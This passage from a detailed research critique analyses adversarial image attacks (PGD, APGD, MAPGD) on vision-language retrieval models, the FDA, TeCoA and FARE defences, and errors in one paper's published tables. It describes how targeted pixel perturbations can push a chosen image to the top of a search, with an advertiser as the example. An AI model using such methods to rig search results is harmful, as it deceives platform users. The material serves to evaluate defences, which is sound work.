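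Researchers can also use APGD without classes. Zhu and colleagues used it to raise a picture's lowest similarity to a list of keywords. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses it to attack models that search for pictures similar to a query picture. With a budget of 4/255, the attack maximizes the squared distance between the query's original and perturbed embeddings. Ordinary CLIP models had no robustness against it. The Torchattacks version of APGD offers only the cross-entropy and DLR losses, so anyone using it to attack a retrieval model has to present the candidates as classes or write a new loss.

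### APGD is one part of AutoAttack

Tian and colleagues write that they tested their models with AutoAttack, cite Croce and Hein for it, and label the results "APGD". These are two different things. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein put together for testing defences:

- APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, run once for each of nine target classes.
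- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches and uses the model's scores but no gradients.

An image counts as broken if any of AutoAttack's four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers with published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one classifier, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. In *Less Is More*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues call AutoAttack a widely recognised standard, but argue that researchers have not examined closely enough what each component contributes.

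"Targeted" has a weaker meaning in AutoAttack than in the dog-treats example. AutoAttack tries each of the nine wrong classes that the model already rates highest, and it succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD was stronger than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons. The advertiser in the dog-treats example has only one target, which may be far from the original image.

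Tian and colleagues most likely ran APGD alone, because they describe MAPGD as a masked version of APGD, not of a whole set of attacks. FAB and the DLR loss would also need rewriting to work with a ranking. In the paper's untargeted results on the undefended ALBEF with a budget of 4/255, PGD succeeded in 94.71% of cases and "APGD" in 83.81%. A set of four attacks that counts a success by any one of them would be unlikely to do so much worse than PGD.

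But the same result is odd for APGD alone. Croce and Hein's experiments suggest that APGD would have a small lead over PGD if both attacks maximised the same loss for the same number of steps. It was 11 points behind PGD in this test, and well ahead in the targeted test on Flickr30K. Undefended retrieval models may behave differently from defended classifiers, but it is at least as likely that the two attacks used different losses or numbers of steps, neither of which Tian and colleagues give in their description of the attacks.

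### The loss used for the first step

Changing the loss can matter even if this affects only the start of the run. Al-Najjar and Jelasity presented versions of APGD that switch losses partway in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, at the ESANN conference in April 2026. APGD computes one gradient before its main loop begins. Their variant A uses cross-entropy for that gradient and DLR for everything after it, and variant B does the reverse. A third version, A+, begins A's main loop with a few extra steps that push the image away from whichever class the model currently ranks tenth. It switches to ordinary DLR once the tenth-ranked class has settled.

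They tested these on classifiers trained to resist attacks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The table gives robust accuracy for two of the models and running time for the second.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Time, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 70.28% | 37.43% | 648 s |
| Variant B | 69.55% | 36.45% | 648 s |
| DLR throughout | 68.23% | 32.52% | 647 s |
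| Variant A | 67.67% | 31.44% | 648 s |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 31.40% | 648 s |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 31.28% | 3,294 s |

A+ comes close to targeted APGD in about a fifth of the time. Variant A beat DLR on all 12 models that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, which is about as much as Croce and Hein gained by replacing PGD with APGD. One reason may be that the first step is twice the budget, so it moves nearly every pixel to an edge of its range, and the loss determines which edge.

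None of the 12 is a retrieval model, so the size of the effect on retrieval models is unknown. Still, it is hard to judge an attack's strength from the label "APGD" without knowing the loss, the starting point and the number of steps.

| | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | Fixed | Starts at twice the budget and halves at checkpoints when progress is poor |
| Memory of past steps | None | A quarter of the previous move, plus the best picture so far |
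| Restart | Only if the attacker repeats the run from a new random start | Returns to the best picture after each halving; the attacker can also repeat the run |
| Settings to choose | Loss, number of steps, step size | Loss, number of steps |

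## What is MAPGD, and what does masking words change?

Tian and colleagues introduced MAPGD, or masked APGD, to test their own defence. The M does not stand for momentum, which plain APGD already has. MAPGD uses the same optimiser as APGD, with the same steps, checkpoints and returns to the best picture, and differs only in how it treats the text. While the attacker computes the pixel changes, a mask hides the function words of the target text from the model, so "a bald eagle on a branch" becomes, in effect, "bald eagle branch".

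The defence is called function-word de-attention (FDA). It rests on the idea that function words make a retrieval model easier to attack.

### Why function words might help an attacker

Altering a picture of dog treats until the model matches it to "bald eagle" is hard, but words like "a" and "on" fit almost any picture. Tian and colleagues suggest that perturbations tend to move the picture towards these words because they are closer to it, which makes the words a weak point.

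Their first evidence is a word-removal test on ALBEF with Flickr30K. They removed verbs, adjectives or function words from the texts and compared the results with those for complete texts. The attack success rate fell only when they removed function words, and this removal also reduced accuracy on unaltered images the least. They do not explain whether the words were missing when they computed the attack, when they scored it, or both.

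The three kinds of word also differ in how often they occur. In "A dog is running on the grass", four of the seven words are function words, one is the main verb and none are adjectives. Function words may have had the largest effect partly because removing them changes the text most.

The other early evidence is a set of attention maps for a single picture. After an attack, the model's attention for the word "her" moved from the right person to the wrong one, and it moved back when Tian and colleagues removed the function words. Their list of function words has no pronouns, so it doesn't include "her".

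### How FDA subtracts attention

FDA works on the cross-attention in the fusion encoder, which compares every text token with every image patch. If F_T stands for the text vectors and F_V for the patch vectors, one attention head computes

A = softmax( Q(F_T) K(F_V)ᵀ / √d ) V(F_V).

Q, K and V are transformations learned in training, and *d* is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns each token's raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1 across the patches.

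FDA adds a second calculation. It runs the text encoder again with every word masked except the function words and the special token that summarises the sentence. This gives a second set of text vectors, F_f, which FDA compares with the same patches:

B = Q(F_f) K(F_V)ᵀ / √d.

B is a table of raw scores with a row for each text token and a column for each patch. FDA applies the softmax across each row to get weights that show which patches a word attends to most, and down each column to get weights that show which word attends most to a given patch. Here is a made-up example with two words and two patches.

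| | Raw scores | Softmax across patches | Softmax across words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 2, 1 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.50 |
| "the" | 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.27, 0.50 |

Multiplying each version by V(F_V) gives two estimates of the distraction that function words cause, A₁ and A₂. FDA subtracts each from the original attention output and keeps the smaller result for every number:

Â = min( A − G(A₁), A − G(A₂) ).

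G is a gate that controls how much FDA subtracts. The formula equals A − max( G(A₁), G(A₂) ), so FDA always subtracts the larger gated estimate. If an entry of A is 0.50 and the two gated estimates are 0.20 and 0.05, the result is 0.30.

FDA adds no trainable parameters. Tian and colleagues fine-tune the model for ten epochs in the usual way, with the subtraction switched on. They apply the subtraction early in the fusion encoder because they think later layers may already have absorbed the distraction. They say they use the first two layers and the first six of the 12 attention heads for all models, but their detailed results show that the main Flickr30K figures for ALBEF and TCL come from a version that uses only the first layer.

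The list of function words started as a stop-word list of 208 words and symbols from an earlier paper on attacking text models. Tian and colleagues shortened it to 91 words, although one version of their paper says 93. The shorter list gave slightly better accuracy and robustness. It contains articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions and prepositions, including some words that matter when describing a picture, such as "under", "above", "no" and "both". The list doesn't distinguish between uses of a word, so "can" counts as a function word even in "a trash can".

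The subtraction is modelled on differential transformers, which compute attention as the difference between two attention maps to cancel noise. Takahashi (2026), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, found that differential attention improves a model's focus on clean inputs but makes it more vulnerable to adversarial ones. FDA subtracts something more specific, so the finding may not apply to it, but any protection FDA gives would have to come from what it subtracts or how it was trained.

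### Does it matter which words FDA subtracts?

Tian and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning ALBEF with other choices of words. They measured the reduction in attack success relative to the undefended model, so a fall from 10% to 8% counts as a 20% reduction.

| Change made during fine-tuning | Average reduction in attack success |
|---|---|
| Function words masked out of the text | 1.56% |
| Attention of "a", "an" and "the" subtracted | 9.28% |
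| Attention of adjectives subtracted | 15.10% |
| Attention of all function words subtracted (FDA) | 23.07% |

The model trained without function words (first row) was barely more robust, though it should have been much harder to attack if those words were the weak point. Its R@1 also fell by 1.9 points in one retrieval direction and 4.7 in the other. Subtracting the attention of adjectives, which do describe the picture, gave about two thirds of FDA's benefit, so much of that benefit may come from training with some kind of subtraction, whichever words it uses. FDA still did best, which is some evidence that function words are a good choice for subtraction.

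In a second comparison, they replaced the word list with a rule. For each text, they measured how similar each token's vector was to the image and subtracted the attention of the least similar tokens. One version selected as many tokens as the text had function words. Another selected every token whose similarity was more than one standard deviation below the mean, and the third used two standard deviations.

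| Tokens chosen | Share on the function-word list | Reduction at 2/255 | Reduction at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as there are function words | 25.95% | 2.44% | 12.81% |
| More than two standard deviations below the mean | 74.53% | 9.38% | 13.86% |
| More than one standard deviation below the mean | 79.49% | 12.85% | 11.54% |
| Function-word list (FDA) | 100% | 27.61% | 18.53% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that robustness rises with the share of function words. This holds at 2/255, but at 4/255 the rule that chose 79% function words gave less protection than the one that chose 26%. The rules also select different numbers of tokens, so the share of function words is not the only difference between rows.

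The same comparison does count against the simpler explanation that any word with little connection to the image is a weak point. Tokens with low similarity to the image were mostly not function words in the first version, and subtracting their attention helped little at the smaller budget.

Neither comparison seems to include MAPGD. Tian and colleagues describe the figures in the first table as averages over PGD and APGD, and FDA has the same average, 23.07%, in both. They left MAPGD out of the first because it cannot be applied to nouns and content words. The evidence that function words are a weak point therefore comes from attacks in which the model could read those words.

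### Attacks designed for a particular defence

An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence. For example, if a defence blurs every picture before the model processes it, an attack computed without the blur may fail because the blur removes its fine pattern. An attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the calculation and find a pattern that survives it. Testing a defence properly therefore requires adaptive attacks.

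A poor adaptive attack is not an adequate test of a defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and three co-authors broke 13 published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive tests. The problem has persisted with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write that researchers typically test these models' defences against a fixed set of attack texts or computationally weak optimisation methods.

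PGD and APGD are already adaptive in one sense when Tian and colleagues run them on a model with FDA, because the attacker can compute gradients through the subtraction. MAPGD also hides the function words in the text, which leaves only the summary token for FDA's second calculation. FDA then has little to subtract when the attacker computes gradients. Tian and colleagues probably mean this when they write that the masks are there to evade FDA, though they don't explain how.

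The obvious drawback of this method is that the attacker optimises the picture for a slightly different calculation from the one that will rank it, because a search with the full caption brings back both the function words and the subtraction. Plain APGD has no such mismatch, so it isn't obvious in advance that MAPGD should be the stronger attack, even against FDA.

### One caption through MAPGD

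Suppose the advertiser wants his dog-treats picture to rank first for "a dog is running on the grass". The list of function words contains "a", "is", "on" and "the".

| Token | a | dog | is | running | on | the | grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible during the attack | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |

The mask is most likely an attention mask, as in FDA. It sets other tokens' attention to a hidden token to zero, so nothing from "on" reaches the vectors for "dog" or "grass". The hidden words keep their positions, so "grass" is still the seventh word, whereas deleting them would have made it the third.

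Here *t* is the full caption and *t*′ is the masked one. At each step, MAPGD follows the gradient of S(*x*, *t*′), where APGD would follow the gradient of S(*x*, *t*). If S is the contrastive similarity, the picture moves towards a sentence vector built from "dog", "running" and "grass". If S is the matching score, the gradient reaches the pixels through the cross-attention of those three words and the summary token. The rest of the algorithm also uses the masked caption, so MAPGD returns the best picture it has found for *t*′, which may not be the best one for *t*.

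The attacker then adds the picture to the collection and runs the search. Tian and colleagues do not say whether the target text is still masked during this search, but their tables suggest that it is not. For the undefended ALBEF in text-to-image retrieval, they list the same success rates before any attack under PGD, APGD and MAPGD. Masking the queries would probably have changed which pictures ranked high by chance. However, they may have measured these starting rates once, with full captions, and reused them for all three attacks.

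The notation also allows the opposite reading of MAPGD's mask. In the formulas for FDA, the "function word mask" keeps function words and hides everything else, which would reduce the target caption to "a is on the". Thousands of captions contain those words, so an attack on that text could hardly make half of all pictures rank first for their own target captions, as MAPGD did on ALBEF with a budget of 2/255. MAPGD's mask must therefore hide the function words.

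### Why does hiding function words help on ALBEF?

Hiding function words made the attack far stronger on the undefended ALBEF. In text-to-image retrieval with a budget of 2/255, the success rate rose from 14.68% for APGD to 65.88% for MAPGD. If function words make a model easier to attack, hiding them should have weakened the attack instead. Evading FDA can't explain the increase, because this model didn't have it, and Tian and colleagues offer no explanation.

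The jump is surprising because both methods search within the same budget around the same original, so every picture that MAPGD finds is also available to APGD. If the test uses the full caption, a perfect search on the full caption would find a picture that scores at least as high as anything MAPGD produces. So either APGD's search failed on most pictures, or its score S was a poor guide to the final ranking. The explanations that follow are conjecture, but they can be partly checked against the published numbers.

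At top 1 with a budget of 4/255, hiding the function words added 58.7 points in image-to-text retrieval and 58.5 points in text-to-image retrieval. One possible reason is that hiding them concentrates the gradient on words that identify the caption. Almost every caption contains "a" or "the", so pixel changes that suit these words improve the picture's match with thousands of texts at once. This is useless in image-to-text retrieval, where the target text has to beat those other texts, but it could still help in text-to-image retrieval, where only the picture's score for one query counts. If this explanation is right, hiding function words should help more in image-to-text retrieval, but the two gains were practically the same.

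A related explanation keeps the idea that perturbations may be drawn to function words. The attack would make easy early gains from these words, then stall before it had made the picture look like a dog on grass to the model. Masking them would force the attack to target the content words. This would explain why MAPGD does better than APGD, but it would also mean that function words had been protecting ALBEF.

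Neither explanation easily accounts for the results on the other models. Under the same conditions, hiding the function words lowered the success rate from 70.55% to 66.66% on TCL, which has the same layout as ALBEF, and from 63.26% to 50.19% on BLIP. The test captions came from the same collection, so the explanation must involve something specific to ALBEF or to how Tian and colleagues attacked it.

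Hiding the words did not help on ALBEF in other tests either. In untargeted attacks with a budget of 2/255, MAPGD's average success rate was 63.19%, compared with 68.13% for APGD. In visual grounding, where the model locates the object that a phrase describes, both attacks had a targeted success rate of 11.16% on one of the two test sets. One would expect a small loss or no change from an attack computed on a slightly wrong text.

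This makes APGD's result on ALBEF look like the odd one. With a budget of 2/255, APGD put 146 of the 1,000 pictures in first place for their target text and only 11 more in places two to five. Doubling the budget raised the total in the top five from 157 to 166, compared with 141 for PGD at the larger budget. An attack that is merely weak should leave many pictures just short of first place and gain a lot from a larger budget. APGD instead succeeded on about a sixth of the pictures and made almost no progress on the rest.

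The search may have stalled on most pictures. For example, if S was the probability of a match, it could start so close to zero for an unrelated caption that the gradient vanishes, as can happen with cross-entropy in untargeted attacks. Masking words in the caption might make the model less certain that the pair is wrong, which would keep the gradient large enough for the search to continue. TCL may have avoided the problem because it was trained differently. A fault in the attack code could also produce this pattern, as could a different loss or number of steps for MAPGD.

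Another result suggests that the mask itself matters. Tian and colleagues also tried a version of FDA that subtracts function words in the text encoder instead of the fusion encoder. Against that model, with a budget of 2/255, the average success rate was 21.86% for APGD and 8.15% for MAPGD. If MAPGD's lead on the ordinary ALBEF came only from more steps or a better loss, MAPGD should have kept some of that lead here. The masked caption was probably a very poor substitute for the full one in this model.

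Someone with the code could settle much of this by computing S, with the full captions, for the pictures that MAPGD produced on the undefended ALBEF. If they score higher than APGD's pictures, APGD's search got stuck, but if they score lower and still rank higher, APGD was maximising the wrong quantity.

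## How often does each attack succeed, and how much does the budget matter?

MAPGD beats APGD by a wide margin on ALBEF but not on TCL or BLIP. The table gives the targeted success rates (%) that Tian and colleagues measured on the undefended models. Each figure averages the top-1 and top-5 rates, with a small correction for images that already ranked high by chance.

| Model and collection | Budget | Text-to-image: PGD | APGD | MAPGD | Image-to-text: PGD | APGD | MAPGD |
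|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, Flickr30K | 2/255 | 3.38 | 14.68 | 65.88 | 0.71 | 14.98 | 58.85 |
| ALBEF, Flickr30K | 4/255 | 8.72 | 16.09 | 80.92 | 7.20 | 15.89 | 77.14 |
| TCL, Flickr30K | 2/255 | 10.29 | 70.55 | 66.66 | 4.11 | 65.58 | 60.79 |
| TCL, Flickr30K | 4/255 | 37.66 | 81.11 | 81.63 | 29.72 | 78.36 | 73.10 |
| BLIP, Flickr30K | 2/255 | 25.10 | 63.26 | 50.19 | 11.83 | 60.08 | 44.35 |
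| BLIP, Flickr30K | 4/255 | 61.18 | 86.39 | 71.27 | 67.00 | 86.08 | 71.60 |
| ALBEF, MSCOCO | 2/255 | 0.95 | 11.01 | 30.47 | 0.35 | 8.86 | 19.40 |
| ALBEF, MSCOCO | 4/255 | 4.71 | 14.48 | 51.20 | 2.41 | 12.18 | 36.17 |

PGD has the lowest success rate in all 16 comparisons (eight rows, two directions each). MAPGD has the highest in all eight comparisons on ALBEF, and APGD has the highest in all four on BLIP, where it leads MAPGD by 13 to 16 points. On TCL, APGD leads in three comparisons and MAPGD leads in the fourth by half a point. An attacker who relied on Tian and colleagues' description of MAPGD as the strongest adaptive attack would therefore choose a less effective method for BLIP.

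With 1,000 attacked pictures, a success rate near 70% has a margin of error of about three points. MAPGD's half-point lead on TCL is therefore too small to mean anything, and APGD's four-point lead there at the smaller budget is only weak evidence that it is the stronger attack. The gaps on ALBEF and BLIP are far too large to be sampling noise. The tables give one figure per setting, so they don't show how much the rates would vary between runs with different random starts.

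The same attack's success rate also varies widely across the three models. At 2/255, compared with its text-to-image rate on ALBEF, PGD's rate is three times as high on TCL and more than seven times as high on BLIP. BLIP is the most accurate of the three on unaltered images, so accuracy on ordinary searches doesn't imply resistance to targeted attacks. APGD succeeds almost five times as often on TCL as on ALBEF. The two models have the same architecture, so the cause must be their training or some difference in how the attacks were run.

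One possible explanation is the extra loss that Yang and colleagues used to tie TCL's whole-image vector to its patch vectors. If the two move together, pixel changes that raise the matching score through the patches will also tend to raise the contrastive similarity, so the picture passes both ranking stages. This is a guess, and BLIP is vulnerable even though it was trained without that loss.

ALBEF ranks 5,000 test pictures on MSCOCO, compared with 1,000 on Flickr30K, and all three attacks succeed less often. At 2/255, MAPGD's text-to-image rate is less than half its rate on Flickr30K. An advertiser on a platform with millions of pictures should expect lower rates than on either collection. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of collection size, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned ALBEF separately on each collection and the captions also differ. MAPGD's rate on MSCOCO is still two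 to four times APGD's, so APGD's poor performance on ALBEF is not confined to one fine-tuned model or one set of captions.

### First place or somewhere in the top five

These are the raw text-to-image rates behind the Flickr30K averages at 4/255, from the paper's appendix. Each cell gives the rate at top 1, then the rate at top 5.

| Model | PGD | APGD | MAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 4.3%, 14.1% | 16.5%, 16.6% | 75.0%, 87.0% |
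| TCL | 21.5%, 54.0% | 80.3%, 82.0% | 75.2%, 88.1% |
| BLIP | 31.8%, 90.6% | 79.8%, 93.0% | 57.9%, 84.7% |

APGD and MAPGD nearly tie on TCL on average because APGD put more pictures in first place, while MAPGD put more in the top five. The differences are larger at a budget of 2/255, where APGD put 660 pictures in first place and MAPGD put 509, but MAPGD got 825 into the top five and APGD got 752.

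One would expect this from an attack on a shortened caption. An image optimised for "dog", "running" and "grass" will come close to "a dog is running on the grass", but the photograph that fits the whole sentence may still rank above it. In image-to-text retrieval, the optimised image also matches every other caption about dogs running on grass, and those captions compete with the target caption. In this direction, APGD beats MAPGD on TCL at both cut-offs.

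PGD looks much better on BLIP if reaching the top five counts as success. At a budget of 4/255, it got 906 of the 1,000 pictures into the top five, more than MAPGD and 24 fewer than APGD, but only 318 came first. To come first, a picture usually has to outrank the photograph that the caption really describes, which is the strongest competitor. PGD's fixed step may be too large for that last improvement, whereas APGD can make its steps smaller as it gets close.

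The cut-off also explains why most of the image-to-text averages are lower. In image-to-text retrieval, the picture's own five captions can fill the top five, so the target text may have to outrank one of them to come fifth. PGD on ALBEF at 2/255 put the target first in 0.30% of cases in both directions, but its top-5 rate was 7.50% for text-to-image and 1.10% for image-to-text. On BLIP at 4/255, all three attacks put the target first more often in image-to-text retrieval than in text-to-image, but put it in the top five less often.

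### Untargeted attacks reverse the order

Tian and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks on ALBEF and BLIP with Flickr30K. The rates below are percentages averaged over both retrieval directions and both cut-offs. There are no untargeted results for TCL.

| Model | Budget | PGD | APGD | MAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 2/255 | 72.67 | 68.13 | 63.19 |
| ALBEF | 4/255 | 94.71 | 83.81 | 81.75 |
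| BLIP | 2/255 | 78.17 | 77.08 | 67.65 |
| BLIP | 4/255 | 99.80 | 94.01 | 89.82 |

Although PGD is the weakest targeted attack in every comparison, it has the highest average in every row here. On BLIP at 4/255, it left the correct result in first place for only one query in a thousand. But on BLIP at 2/255, APGD pushed the correct picture out of the top five for 67.40% of text queries, compared with 61.79% for PGD.

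Different losses or numbers of steps are still a likely reason for the reversal. Another possible reason is that an untargeted attack, which can succeed in many directions, benefits more from large steps than from careful refinement. That would favour PGD's constant steps, although APGD also starts with very large ones.

In the untargeted test, PGD and APGD both find pixel changes that badly disrupt ALBEF's rankings, so its low targeted rates can't be explained by unusable gradients or by attacks that are broken in general. At 4/255, APGD spoiled 84% of the results in that test but placed only about 16% of the targets, so the obstacle must involve the targeted objective.

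Hiding function words lowered the untargeted success rate in all four rows, by two to nine points. MAPGD therefore beats APGD only in targeted retrieval on ALBEF, apart from that half point on TCL.

It also disappears on ALBEF in visual grounding, where a targeted attack succeeds if the box the model draws around an object overlaps enough with a wrong box the attacker chose. The test images come in two sets, A and B.

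| Targeted attacks on visual grounding | PGD | APGD | MAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, 2/255 | 6.70% | 11.16% | 11.16% |
| Set A, 4/255 | 7.89% | 11.16% | 11.75% |
| Set B, 2/255 | 6.07% | 7.08% | 7.42% |
| Set B, 4/255 | 4.39% | 8.06% | 8.06% |

The correction for chance matters much more in grounding than in retrieval because ALBEF already chose the "wrong" box for 10.40% of the unaltered images in set A and 20.93% in set B. APGD raised the figure in set A to 20.40%. That is a gain of 10 points out of a possible 89.6, or the 11.16% in the table. In untargeted attacks on grounding, PGD again had the highest success rate, with 27.46% at 2/255, while APGD and MAPGD both reached about 20%.

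### What does a larger budget buy?

Every picture allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so a perfect search could never do worse with the larger budget. To a first approximation, the largest possible rise in the score doubles, because each pixel value can move twice as far in the direction of its gradient. How much the larger budget raises the success rate depends heavily on the attack.

PGD gains the most in relative terms. On Flickr30K, doubling the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 multiplied its text-to-image success rate by between 2.4 and 3.7, and its image-to-text rate by between 5.7 and 10. No APGD or MAPGD rate on Flickr30K doubled. But when an attack starts near zero, even a small gain produces a large ratio, and an attack that already succeeds 70% of the time cannot double its rate. A fairer measure is the share of failures at 2/255 that became successes at 4/255, which the next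 table gives, calculated from the text-to-image rates on Flickr30K.

| Failures that became successes | PGD | APGD | MAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 5.5% | 1.7% | 44.1% |
| TCL | 30.5% | 35.9% | 44.9% |
| BLIP | 48.2% | 63.0% | 42.3% |

Raising the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 turned a little over 40% of MAPGD's failures into successes on all three models. For APGD, the share ranges from almost none on ALBEF, where the budget hardly matters, to nearly two thirds on BLIP, where it limits the attack a great deal. These are net figures, since some pictures may have succeeded at 2/255 and failed at 4/255.

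Tian and colleagues don't report PGD's settings, but its gains from a larger budget suggest something about them. The budget restricts PGD only when a pixel value reaches the edge of its permitted range. If the steps had been too few or too small to reach that edge, a larger budget would have changed little except the random start. So either many pixel values had reached the edge at 2/255, or the step size increased with the budget.

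Studies of transfer between models often allow a budget of 8/255, four times the smaller budget here (2/255). At 8/255, the perturbation may become visible in smooth areas such as a clear sky. A transfer rate at 8/255 and a white-box rate at 2/255 are measured under different conditions, because the transfer attacker has less access to the model but can change the image more.

The published rates for the three attacks stop at a budget of 4/255. On TCL and BLIP, APGD could not gain much more at 8/255, because it already succeeds more than 80% of the time in text-to-image retrieval. On ALBEF, the last doubling of the budget raised its rate from 14.68% to 16.09%, which suggests that another would add a point or two. That estimate assumes the same obstacle would remain at 8/255, but a large enough budget might let the attack overcome it and improve suddenly.

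### Why does APGD stop at one picture in six on ALBEF?

When APGD gets a picture into the top five results for its target caption, the picture usually ranks first. On ALBEF at 4/255, APGD put 165 of the 1,000 Flickr30K pictures in first place and only one more in places two to five. On MSCOCO, it put 713 of 5,000 in first place and another 27 in places two to five. The pattern also holds on TCL, where 803 of APGD's 820 top-five pictures came first. ALBEF is unusual in how many pictures fail to reach the top five.

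ALBEF's shortlist could produce this pattern if the attack raises the matching score but barely changes the contrastive similarity. The shortlist holds 128 of 1,000 pictures, so an unrelated picture has a 12.8% chance of being on it before the attack. If the attack then gives every attacked picture already on the shortlist a matching score close to 1, about 13% of attacked pictures would come first and hardly any would come second to fifth. A larger budget would make little difference, because it wouldn't get the other pictures onto the shortlist. APGD's top-1 rates were 14.6% and 16.5%, close to this prediction.

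However, the same reasoning fails for image-to-text retrieval. The shortlist there holds 128 of 5,000 captions, so the target would be on it by chance only 2.6% of the time, but APGD put the target first in 14.4% of cases at 2/255 and 15.7% at 4/255. On MSCOCO, the chance rate is 2.6% for a shortlist of 128 from 5,000 pictures and 5.1% for one of 256, but APGD's top-1 rates were 10.2% and 14.3%. The explanation also doesn't fit MAPGD's results. With the same shortlist, MAPGD got 87% of the Flickr30K pictures into the top five, so it must have raised their contrastive similarity too. If APGD used the same loss, it should have done the same.

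The results fit better with APGD's search stalling on most pictures. Its success rate on Flickr30K is nearly the same in both retrieval directions and at both budgets. At 4/255, the rate is only slightly lower on MSCOCO, which has five times as many competitors. If many pictures had ended just short of the top five, the success rate should have depended more on the number of competitors.

Some evidence also suggests that the search gets stuck on function words. In an earlier version of their paper, Tian and colleagues report a test of targeted PGD at 4/255 on the 1,000 Flickr30K pictures. The share of pictures that were more similar to the function words of their text than to its content words rose from zero before the attack to 80.3% afterwards. The model was probably ALBEF, on which the same kind of attack got only 14.1% of the pictures into the top five for their target. If so, many of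 the pictures moved towards words like "a" and "on" without gaining a useful rank. The test used PGD, so the result may not hold for APGD.

Ranking all the pictures by matching score, without a shortlist, would separate the two explanations. If APGD's success rate then rose sharply, the shortlist was the obstacle; if it stayed near 16%, the search had failed. For Flickr30K, this test would score a million pairs, only about 1.6 times the 640,000 scored in an ordinary test with a shortlist.

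### Errors in the published tables

The main table contains 48 targeted success rates for undefended models. The formula worked out earlier reproduces 43 of them from the top-1 and top-5 rates in the appendix, allowing for a few mistyped digits. For example, the appendix lists TCL's top-1 rate under APGD as 78.80%, which is impossible because it exceeds the top-5 rate of 78.60%. Replacing it with 77.80%, which matches the gain of 77.80 points printed beside it, reproduces the main table's figure.

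The other five do not match. All are still in the version that Tian and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026.

| Result | Appendix: top 1, top 5 | Main table | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, MSCOCO, image-to-text, MAPGD, 4/255 | 50.10%, 81.90% | 36.17% | Copied from Flickr30K, text-to-image, 2/255 |
| TCL, Flickr30K, image-to-text, MAPGD, 2/255 | 50.70%, 58.90% | 60.79% | Unknown |
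| BLIP, Flickr30K, text-to-image, PGD, 2/255 | 2.50%, 46.10% | 25.10% | The second figure belongs to APGD |
| BLIP, Flickr30K, text-to-image, APGD, 2/255 | 80.50%, 75.20% | 63.26% | First figure in the wrong column, second copied from TCL |
| BLIP, Flickr30K, text-to-image, MAPGD, 2/255 | 57.90%, 84.70% | 50.19% | Copied from 4/255 |

For MSCOCO, the main table is almost certainly right. The appendix figures average 66%, which would make MAPGD more successful in image-to-text retrieval than in text-to-image retrieval (51.20%), whereas the opposite is true in its other three tests on ALBEF. The copied row also repeats the bracketed gains from the Flickr30K table.

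The two BLIP errors for PGD and APGD seem to come from a single mistake. Moving 46.10% and 80.50% one column to the right makes them APGD's top-1 and top-5 rates, and the formula then gives 63.26%, which matches the main table. PGD's true top-5 rate is missing, but it would have to be about 47.9% to produce the 25.10%.

The TCL discrepancy is the only one that leaves real doubt about a success rate. If the appendix is right, APGD leads MAPGD by almost 11 points in that test instead of five, but the order of the attacks stays the same.

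Some errors lie outside these 48 figures. In a comparison of different versions of FDA, the MAPGD averages listed for undefended TCL, 62.37% and 79.03%, are ALBEF's. The main table gives the correct values, about 63.7% and 77.4%. For visual grounding, the appendix has identical APGD and MAPGD rates at both budgets, although the main results differ. In the rows for defended models, the image-to-text APGD rates for two rival defences on ALBEF at 2/255 also repeat their text-to-image rates on MSCOCO.

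## Do the defences tested against these attacks hold?

None of the three defences that Tian and colleagues tested stops targeted attacks on retrieval. Their own defence, FDA, subtracts the attention of function words inside the fusion encoder. In text-to-image retrieval, it cuts the success rate of the best attack by about a third on BLIP and by about a tenth or less on ALBEF. On TCL, it hardly helps at a budget of 2/255 and raises the success rate at 4/255. The other two defences, TeCoA and FARE, come from work on CLIP and mostly make ALBEF easier to attack.

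### What TeCoA and FARE train on

TeCoA and FARE are both forms of adversarial training. For each training image, they use PGD to search for the most damaging perturbation, then adjust the image encoder to make it more robust to that perturbation.

Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2022. It uses labelled photographs from ImageNet and turns each class name into a short text, such as "A photo of a bald eagle". If *t*ᵧ is the text for the correct class, PGD maximises and the training minimises

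−log [ exp(*s*(*x* + δ, *t*ᵧ)) / Σₖ exp(*s*(*x* + δ, *t*ₖ)) ].

TeCoA trains the model to keep a perturbed picture close to the text for its own class and away from the texts for other classes. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of such defences, credits the TeCoA paper with the observation that ordinary adversarial training ruins CLIP because it breaks the alignment between images and texts.

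Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, objected that TeCoA preserves this alignment only for the ImageNet class names. The loss ignores every other text, so training can distort how pictures match them. Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels or texts at all. If φ₀ is the original image encoder and φ the one in training, FARE minimises

‖φ(*x* + δ) − φ₀(*x*)‖²

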